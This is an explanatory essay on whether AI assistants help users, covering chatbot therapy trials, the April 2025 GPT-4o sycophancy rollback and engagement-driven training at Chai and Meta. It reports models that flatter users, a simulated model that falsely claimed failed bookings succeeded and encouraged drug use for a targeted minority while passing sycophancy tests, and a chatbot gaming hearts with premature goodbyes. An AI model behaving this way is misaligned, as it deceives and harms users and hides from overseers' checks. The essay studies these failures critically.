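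Anxiety fell more among users who chose the app's guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then picks an exercise. These users, like those who kept returning to Ash, may have been more motivated than the others. McFadyen and colleagues treat the result as an idea to test in a later trial, which could assign guided sessions at random.

The app might still help more than a workbook when people get no reminders. In this study, weekly surveys reminded both groups that they were supposed to be working on their mood, and 83% of each group answered the last one. Without those surveys, many people might open an app but never a workbook. On this view, engagement matters until someone has done the exercises, and further minutes add little.

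### Compared with nothing

Chatbots look better in trials where the comparison group gets no help. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial in which 147 adults were given ChatMind (a therapy chatbot), ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Compared with the group given nothing, depression on the main questionnaire fell by 0.47 SD with ChatMind and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing.

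The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any outcome, though 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions and only 39% of the ChatMind group did. Finishing the sessions may still make a difference, because with 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Kuta and colleagues also measured completion differently in the two groups, tracking ChatMind users through the app but relying on ChatGPT users to confirm their own sessions.

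In another trial, all three measures looked favourable. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students either to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Flourish has a chatbot that suggests short activities, many involving other people, such as complimenting someone. Students used it on 3.5 days a week on average, although the researchers had asked for only two. When asked what using it was like, 58% volunteered that their wellbeing had improved. By the sixth week, their positive mood was 0.33 SD higher than the waiting group's, and their loneliness had fallen slightly more.

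The benefits were small, and several were only just statistically significant. Depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change. Students on a waiting list know they are missing something, and those with the app know they are supposed to feel better, which could explain part of the difference. Two of the researchers are employees and board members of the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Still, the trial shows that an app can be used often, praised by its users and measurably beneficial, perhaps because this one prompts people to leave it and do things with others. Students spent only about 5 to 20 minutes a week in it.

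The three measures also agreed in an older trial with a more demanding comparison. In 2017, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* reported on two weeks with Woebot, a scripted chatbot that predates today's language models. Most of the students given Woebot used it nearly every day. The Woebot group viewed it more favourably than the comparison group viewed written information about mental health, and the Woebot group's depression fell significantly. But only the Woebot group was taught CBT, so the trial could not separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the therapy. The Limbic trial separated them by putting the same CBT material in both the app and the workbook, and found that the chatbot increased use without providing extra relief.

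*GenAI-DBT* (2026) provides weak evidence of the same pattern. It compared a web page, a general chatbot and a purpose-built one for teaching mindfulness over 30 days. People rated all three as acceptably easy to use. The purpose-built chatbot had the highest weekly adherence, but the groups differed little in how they said they were doing. With 45 people split three ways, the study could have detected only a very large difference in outcomes.

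These results suggest that a chatbot can help someone who would otherwise get nothing, but that much of the help may come from the exercises, the attention or the expectation of improvement rather than from the conversation that keeps people in the app. Larger benefits are possible. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a 210-person trial of the chatbot Therabot by Heinz and colleagues, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell significantly. It also cites a review by Hua and colleagues, which found that only 16% of mental health chatbots built on language models had been rigorously tested for whether they work, and research by Zhong and colleagues (2024), which found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

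## What happens when a company chooses a model by return visits and ratings?

Trials that measure outcomes take weeks or months, and companies often update their assistants faster than that. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in about a year. A company working at that speed tends to choose between versions using the data it already has, mostly ratings and usage. In April 2025, one version of GPT-4o did better on both but flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

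### The April 2025 update

There are two main accounts of what happened. OpenAI published its own, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

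OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A system message, which gives the model standing instructions, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the one launched with the update had unintended effects.

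According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its account, OpenAI confirms that users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests track, but doesn't say how often people returned to this version.

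Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". One member told the Times that the model felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in its praise. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but says that they worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing.

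OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's published guidelines already included an instruction not to flatter users. A few testers were uneasy about the model, but its metrics were good, and OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

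The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### Why the numbers agreed

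| Evidence | Kind of measure | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences in the A/B test | Reported satisfaction | Favoured the update | OpenAI, and unnamed employees |
| Daily return visits | Engagement | Favoured the update | Unnamed employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Tests of maths, coding and chat | Proxy for usefulness | Generally good | OpenAI |
| Hands-on testing | Expert judgement | Slightly off | OpenAI, and an unnamed team member |
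| Public complaints | Reported satisfaction, volunteered | Strongly against | Both accounts |

Neither account mentions a measure of actual benefit. Ratings and return visits may have looked like two separate reasons to release HH, but flattery can raise both. Someone who hears that her plan is brilliant may click thumbs up and come back the next day with another plan. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated replies that agreed with them as higher in quality and said they were more likely to ask again. Two measures that point the same way are reassuring only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

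OpenAI also trained the model partly on votes, then tested it partly by counting votes. This kind of test can show that the training succeeded in pleasing users, but not that pleasing them was the right goal.

### How the best-rated version can be the wrong one

An invented example shows how this can happen even when users reward real help. Suppose a company has ten versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest rating. Each version's rating R is the sum of the real help it gives, B, and its flattery, F:

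R = B + F

Help, flattery and ratings are all measured from the average version, which scores 0 on each. Suppose that help and flattery vary independently between versions and follow bell curves, with an SD of 1 for help and 2 for flattery. The SD of the ratings is then √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, so the top-rated of ten versions has an average rating of about 1.54 × √5 = 3.44.

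Help accounts for 1 of the 5 units of variance in the ratings and flattery for the other 4. On average the winner's lead divides in the same proportion, into 0.69 of help and 2.75 of flattery. The winner is therefore more helpful than the average version. But suppose each unit of flattery costs the user 0.3 units of benefit, for instance because people act on bad plans that the assistant has praised:

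Benefit = 0.69 − 0.3 × 2.75 = 0.69 − 0.83 = −0.14

Users would have been slightly better off if the company had picked a version at random. Trying more versions makes things worse:

| Versions tried | Winner's rating | Help | Flattery | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.01 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | −0.22 |

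With these standard deviations, choosing by rating harms users if each unit of flattery reduces their benefit by more than 0.25, and helps them if the reduction is smaller. If the reduction were 0.2, the highest-rated of ten models would benefit users 0.14 more than the average model, instead of 0.14 less.

The result also depends on the example's other assumptions. Versions that help more may also flatter less, which would make ratings a better guide. A little warmth may do no harm, while extreme flattery may do a lot, so each increase in flattery is unlikely to do the same amount of harm. The example also ignores random error in the ratings. The assumption that flattery varies more than help is invented, but it could well hold in the last round of a real selection. HH and its rivals had all done well on tests of intelligence, so they may have differed little in ability, and the votes would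 then have depended on tone.

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. People involved in the training said that early versions trained heavily on them hardly improved on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the method because 4o was so popular, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

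Adding return visits to the example wouldn't help if they also depend on B + F, because the same version would win. A test that measures flattery separately would help a great deal. If the company knew F exactly, it could subtract 1.3 × F from each rating, which leaves B − 0.3 × F, the benefit to the user. The best of ten versions on that score would be about 1.79 units better than average. A real sycophancy test is less exact, and the company would still need trials that measure outcomes to learn that each unit of flattery reduces the benefit by 0.3 units and not 0.1.

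### Chai's longer conversations

Some companies have openly selected for engagement. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would continue the conversation. For every message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. Generating 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but cost more and risked slowing the app down.

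The company's best results were conversations up to 70% longer and a 30% rise in the share of users still active on day 30. One A/B test compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Return rate on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

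In Irvine and colleagues' study, the reward model that lengthened conversations most improved the return rate least. They had assumed that captivated users would both talk longer and come back more. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. Users with very long sessions had fewer sessions, though this was only a correlation.

Chai's researchers regarded engagement and entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot, and measured nothing else about users' lives. Someone who wants an amusing half hour may want no benefit beyond a conversation she enjoys and chooses to repeat. But selecting a model by engagement would also favour replies that keep a lonely person talking when she had meant to call a friend, and Chai could not distinguish the two cases with the measures it used.

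### Training on simulated votes

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what could happen when a company trains a model on its users' votes. Language models played the users and judged the replies. The researchers trained Meta's small Llama 3 model on these judgements over several rounds.

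In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it supported the idea. The chatbot gave sound advice at first but learned to encourage them.

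Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding bad advice, since it is unrealistic to suppose that everyone does. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it continued to advise the others properly. Suppose 1,000 people use such a chatbot and 800 approve of it. If it wins the approval of 20 dissatisfied users by telling them what they want to hear, approval rises from 80% to 82%. The company would see a small improvement, and the other 980 users would notice nothing wrong.

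Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of it instead.

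The simulations involved no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users reward them. They also suggest that the sycophancy test OpenAI lacked might have caught HH, which flattered people generally, but could miss a model that misleads only a few users.

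### Meta's hearts

Meta has reported a similar experiment with real users. People who use its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They then trained two chatbots to be helpful and safe and to earn hearts, one with a small weight on hearts and the other with three times that weight.

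In an A/B test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the large one. The 28% rise amounted to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The company got them by changing how the chatbot spoke to everyone who used it. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one. That score is also a proxy, because it comes from a model trained on the preferences of paid annotators.

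The chatbot also said goodbye more often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so many hearts had gone to farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the large weight, and in some conversations the chatbot kept saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

HH erred in the other direction, by continuing too readily. In both cases the company rewarded approval and got more of a trait that happened to accompany it. The F in the example above could therefore stand for any feature that wins votes without helping users, and a company may not know in advance which one it will be.

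*CharacterFlywheel*, which describes Meta's work on characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, shows that engagement can also fall when a company trains too hard on a reward model, which predicts what people will like. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released increased engagement, and the exception was version 12. In users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more often than usual, but people who used version 12 engaged with it 2.9% less. Meta's researchers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning sign. This rule protects engagement from a faulty reward model, but it doesn't protect users if engagement is the wrong goal.

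### Users exposed the fault

Defenders of user feedback can fairly point out that users found the problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests, A/B trials and expert reviewers had not stopped HH, but public complaints led the company to act within two days of the full release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked the people who had spoken up. The episode doesn't justify ignoring users, because it shows that their complaints can contain information missing from their votes.

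Someone who rates a reply usually sees only her own conversation, so if ChatGPT calls her idea excellent, she may believe it. Once people had posted their conversations online, anyone could see that ChatGPT also praised bad ideas such as a soggy cereal cafe, so its praise meant little. People could also test the model with deliberately bad ideas and explain exactly what was wrong with its replies, which they can't do with a thumbs down.

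Public complaint works best when a fault is obvious and annoying. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding, and it was again the default model for hundreds of millions of people.

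People who believe the flattery may send praise instead of complaints. In March, one of the first signs of trouble was a wave of emails to Altman and other leaders from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that a user can be in serious trouble without wanting to complain about the assistant. They don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, and HH was available for only a few days.

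In August 2025, public complaints pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. The company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate users, and many people protested that the new model was cold, so OpenAI soon gave paying users access to 4o again. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had received "clear feedback" from subscribers, some of whom preferred the older model's warmth. OpenAI withdrew 4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

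Some of those users may have been right that 4o helped them. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* describes a man who says 4o talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. The same article reports 13 lawsuits over users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A company cannot learn from votes or petitions how many people a model helped and how many it harmed. It would have to compare what happened to people who used different versions.

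### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testers. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. That commitment addresses the April decision, since good A/B results would no longer outweigh testers' concerns by default.

In its first statement, the company blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like the delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues tested, long-term satisfaction is a help only if people eventually learn how the advice turned out. And someone who is growing dependent on an assistant may be satisfied with it for months.

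OpenAI publicly played down time spent as a measure of success in August 2025, but daily use remained a target. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This goal is compatible with OpenAI's earlier position, but the company could meet it as easily with a more flattering assistant as with a more useful one.

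### Has sycophancy fallen?

Sycophancy has probably declined, by the companies' own tests. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary results for GPT-5, in which sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These A/B tests improve on the one used to approve HH because they measured how often the model was sycophantic instead of how much people liked it. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of company announcements, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than its earlier Opus 4.1. GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models when the company withdrew it in February 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*.

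These figures don't show whether users are better off, and the simulations by Williams and colleagues are a reason not to rely on general tests alone. A company can also prolong conversations without flattery, for example by ending each answer with a hint of something more. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI also cut back such "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default model introduced in May avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. Both changes could reduce how many messages people send, so a company that judged its models by message counts would have a reason to reject them.

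Outsiders may eventually learn more about how OpenAI weighs these measures. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects. Those records could show how far HH was ahead of the other versions in votes and return visits, which neither OpenAI's account nor the Times investigation gives.

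## Which arguments about whether assistants serve users depend on mixing the measures?

People often have evidence about one measure and draw a conclusion about another. Such arguments aren't worthless, but each needs a further premise, and somebody has to find evidence for it. Six are common:

| Premise | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| People come back to the assistant | It is useful | Most people who return do so because it helped them |
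| People rate it highly | It helps them | They can tell, when they rate it, whether it has helped |
| Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day | It is safe for them | Harm depends on time, and few users are far from the average |
| Heavy users are lonelier | It makes people lonely | Heavy and light users would be equally lonely if they used it equally |
| Users' wellbeing did not change | It is useless | The study would have detected any benefit worth having |
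| Users like this version | Replacing it with one they like less is paternalism | What they like is what they want on reflection |

### People come back, so it is useful

In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", since ChatGPT can now book a doctor's appointment while the user does something else.

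The two claims are compatible, because someone can visit often and stay briefly. But if success can shorten visits, it can also make them rarer. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who prepares for a difficult conversation with her boss. She has no reason to raise the subject again if the conversation goes well, but she may return that evening if it goes badly.

OpenAI also wrote that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will subscribe. That may be true, but anyone who treats return visits as a sign of help is assuming the converse, that people come back because it helped them.

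Suppose an assistant helps 500 of its 1,000 users, and 90% of those 500 return within a week, as do 60% of the rest. Then 750 people return, and 60% of them were helped. A return visit is therefore weak evidence of help, since it raises the probability that a user was helped only from 50% to 60%. If the company then adds a daily reminder that raises the return rate among users who weren't helped from 60% to 80%, the overall return rate rises from 75% to 85% without the assistant helping anyone new. The share of returning users who were helped falls to 53%.

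To supply the missing premise, a company could ask a random sample of returning users how their last task turned out. It would learn more from experiments that raise the return rate and also measure an outcome. OpenAI said in the statement that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

### People rate it highly, so it helps

The missing premise is sometimes true. A programmer who has just run the suggested code can tell whether it works, but the Turkish students who practised with plain GPT-4 couldn't tell that they had learned less. So the premise has to be tested separately for each task, in studies that collect ratings and outcomes from the same people.

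Ratings also depend on the question asked. Social media companies often survey a sample of users about individual posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises lessons from this practice, drawing on public evidence and a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several workshop participants had struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. For example, asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar and hardly separates good posts from very good ones. Participants also got noticeably different answers when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was good for the world.

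An assistant's company also has to choose how to word its questions to users. Two versions of a tutor could rank in opposite orders depending on whether the company asks "Did you like this answer?" or "Could you now do this yourself?"

### When can a proxy stand in for benefit?

Companies have to use proxies for some decisions, and so do medical researchers. A trial may measure blood pressure, for example, in place of what patients care about, such as avoiding a stroke. This kind of substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, can save years of waiting, but it can also mislead researchers.

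People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as patients who took the placebo.

A proxy can therefore stand in for benefit only if it responds to a change in the product as benefit does. It should rise when a new version helps people more and fall when one helps them less. A correlation between users does not establish this, even a perfect one. Suppose three students use an assistant to revise for an exam, and the company then releases a new version that leaves the last step of each explanation for tomorrow:

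| Student | Days used, old version | Points gained, old version | Days used, new version | Points gained, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dev | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Eli | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

With the old version, every student gained one point more than the number of days they used it. An analyst who knows this and sees average use rise to four days would predict an average gain of five points, but the real gain is three. If she checked the correlation again among users of the new version, it would still be perfect, so the check would not reveal her error.

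She needs past experiments that measured both return visits and exam results. With 20 such A/B tests, she could see how often the version that brought more students back also taught them more. She would still have to consider the kind of change being tested, because return visits might track benefit well when engineers fix errors or speed up replies, but stop tracking it when they alter the assistant's personality, as with the GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering.

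Social media companies have found that an early result can fail to predict later results even on the same measure. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality signals, including those that demoted clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

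According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that platforms use to decide on a launch typically run one or two weeks. Facebook's change would probably have looked good at that point and YouTube's bad, and both impressions would have been wrong even for a company that cared only about long-term use.

These cases also show that companies can sometimes improve quality and engagement together. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement brings more people back than showing them in chronological order. They also found that companies can bring back still more people by adding other signals, such as scores for a post's quality or predictions of how users would answer a survey about it. The evidence on surveys comes mostly from platforms' reports at the workshop, not from published experiments. All of these findings measure how many people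 return, so they show that better signals can help companies keep users, but not that users' lives improved.

### Would long-term satisfaction be a better proxy?

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would avoid the problem of users voting too early, because Ana would have sat her exam before anyone asked whether she was satisfied. Joe Edelman, a co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, objects that long-term satisfaction would also track addiction.

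Ben, the widower who talks to a companion chatbot every night, shows how that could happen. After six months he might sincerely say he is very satisfied with it. But if his friends have stopped calling because he never goes out, the chatbot may be the best part of his day partly because it replaced their company. He is comparing it with the life he has now, and waiting another year to ask him would make that comparison more misleading.

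The objection applies to only some of the people who use a product too much. Many smokers wish they could stop, and a survey could identify assistant users in a similar position by asking whether they would like to use it less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people missed the chatbot more while enjoying it less, and their falling satisfaction would identify them too. Edelman's point is strongest for people who enjoy the assistant as much as ever and have stopped missing whatever they gave up for it.

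Satisfaction with a whole product is also hard to use in practice because it barely moves. Platforms at the workshop agreed that most of their ranking changes affected it too little for an experiment to detect reliably. When Facebook rebuilt its feed around interactions between friends and family, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A company choosing between two similar versions of an assistant would seldom get a clear answer from a survey of overall satisfaction.

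Long-term satisfaction is still a better measure of benefit than a vote cast within seconds, particularly for advice whose results users eventually see. For companionship, a company would do better to ask Ben how often he sees his friends and compare his answer with those of people who got a different version of the assistant.

### Teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day, so it is safe

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI published *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. The Indian Express reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI pubblica dati positivi su ChatGPT for Teens* adds that OpenAI contrasted this with the roughly five hours a day they spend on social media.

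OpenAI released the figures while companies were under scrutiny over the risks of chatbots to children. Readers could easily take them as proof that ChatGPT is safe, though OpenAI did not claim that.

An average reveals little about the heaviest users. If 99 of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day and one used it for four hours, the average would be just over 14 minutes. A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. Nearly 1.2 million teenagers used one of ChatGPT's study tools in a single week, so 1% of all its teenage users must be at least roughly 12,000 people. Milton, in *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots*, describes a similar spread in data from the phones of nearly 6,500 Americans aged 4 to 17. They averaged a few minutes a day or less, but some spent more than 40.

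According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), OpenAI also reported that over 80% of the teenagers who had sessions of more than three hours had made at least one request related to learning. But that reassuring figure would include a boy who asks one question about photosynthesis and then talks about his break-up until two in the morning.

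The company also found that when a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of conversations. Chats also end without a reminder, so this figure needs to be compared with equally long chats that had none. The reminder does almost nothing if 45% of those chats stop within any given five minutes, but it works well if only 10% do. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random share of long chats.

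A more basic difficulty is that harm need not depend on time. Five minutes of conversation about how to hide an eating disorder could harm a teenager far more than three hours of geometry. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the risk from a conversation's content and published its results on the same day as OpenAI. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before OpenAI launched its teen version in August and half after.

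Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those prompts contained each kind of help:

| The reply included | Before the teen version | With the teen version |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
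| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Clinical reviewers thought much of what ChatGPT wrote in these replies was sound. But when testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's account and spent up to an hour on each discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, no parental alert arrived. L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that most of this testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours first. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, so the objection weakens the result but does not refute it.

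Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so OpenAI's figure for how people respond to them would leave out a teenager who keeps opening new chats.

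Adults wrote this test's prompts to be alarming, so the percentages don't show how often real teenagers get a poor reply, or what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute that ran the test gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

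Both organisations could be right, because OpenAI measured time and Common Sense Media measured replies, but neither measured outcomes. To support a claim of safety, researchers would have to track teenagers' sleep, distress and schoolwork, ideally with safeguards randomly assigned to different groups, and look separately at the few who use ChatGPT most or raise the most serious subjects. Until then, tests of replies are more relevant to safety than minutes of use. California's Adam's Law, which OpenAI endorsed, takes effect in July 2027 and sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks.

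Another reason to be careful with ratings is that a company may train on choices made by users who are in no state to judge. In one conversation, a tester claimed to have gone four days without sleep and to be hearing voices, and ChatGPT asked which of two responses the tester preferred.

### Heavy users are lonelier, so it makes people lonely

Loneliness may lead people to use assistants more, so the missing premise needs support from an experiment that changes how much people use them. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the conclusion may be partly right for users like its participants, although the usual argument for it is poor. Critics who notice the flaw sometimes conclude that assistants are harmless, which doesn't follow either.

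Arguments that favour the product can have the same gap. OpenAI began rolling out the teen version in August and reported that users with access to it sent more messages about education. If it compared these users with teenagers earlier in the summer, the start of the school year could explain the whole increase. If it compared them with similar teenagers still waiting for the new version, the result would be much stronger evidence that the version changed what they sent, but it still would not show whether they learned more.

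### Wellbeing did not change, so it is useless

A null result can mean that the benefit was too small for the study to detect, that it went to only a few people, or that it was of another kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that even large changes to social media feeds usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. By Lehr's rule, detecting 0.05 SD takes 6,400 people in each group, many more than any assistant trial described so far had.

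An effect that is small on average could be large for some users. Suppose an assistant improves the wellbeing of one user in 20 by half a standard deviation and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is 0.025 SD, and a trial would need 25,600 people per group to detect it. If researchers could predict which users would benefit, for example people with a particular illness, they could run a trial on only those users with 64 in each group.

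Narrow questions often detect effects that broad ones miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. Another platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers among teenagers, but that their general wellbeing was very hard to raise. An assistant that helps someone file a correct tax return has done what she wanted, but a wellbeing questionnaire would not detect that help.

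Companies can't use the same null results to show that their products are harmless. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in wellbeing between those with its new feed and those who had gone six months without it. That is decent evidence against a large average effect, but it doesn't rule out harm to a minority or effects that reach everyone at once. If a feed rewards angry posts, publishers may write more of them, and people in both groups of the experiment will see them.

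To argue that an assistant is useless, a critic needs a trial that compares it with what people would otherwise have used and measures the outcome they wanted. The trial's range of plausible effects must exclude any benefit large enough to matter. The Limbic trial comes close to establishing one narrow claim, that the chatbot relieved symptoms no better than a workbook with the same exercises.

### Overriding what users like is paternalism

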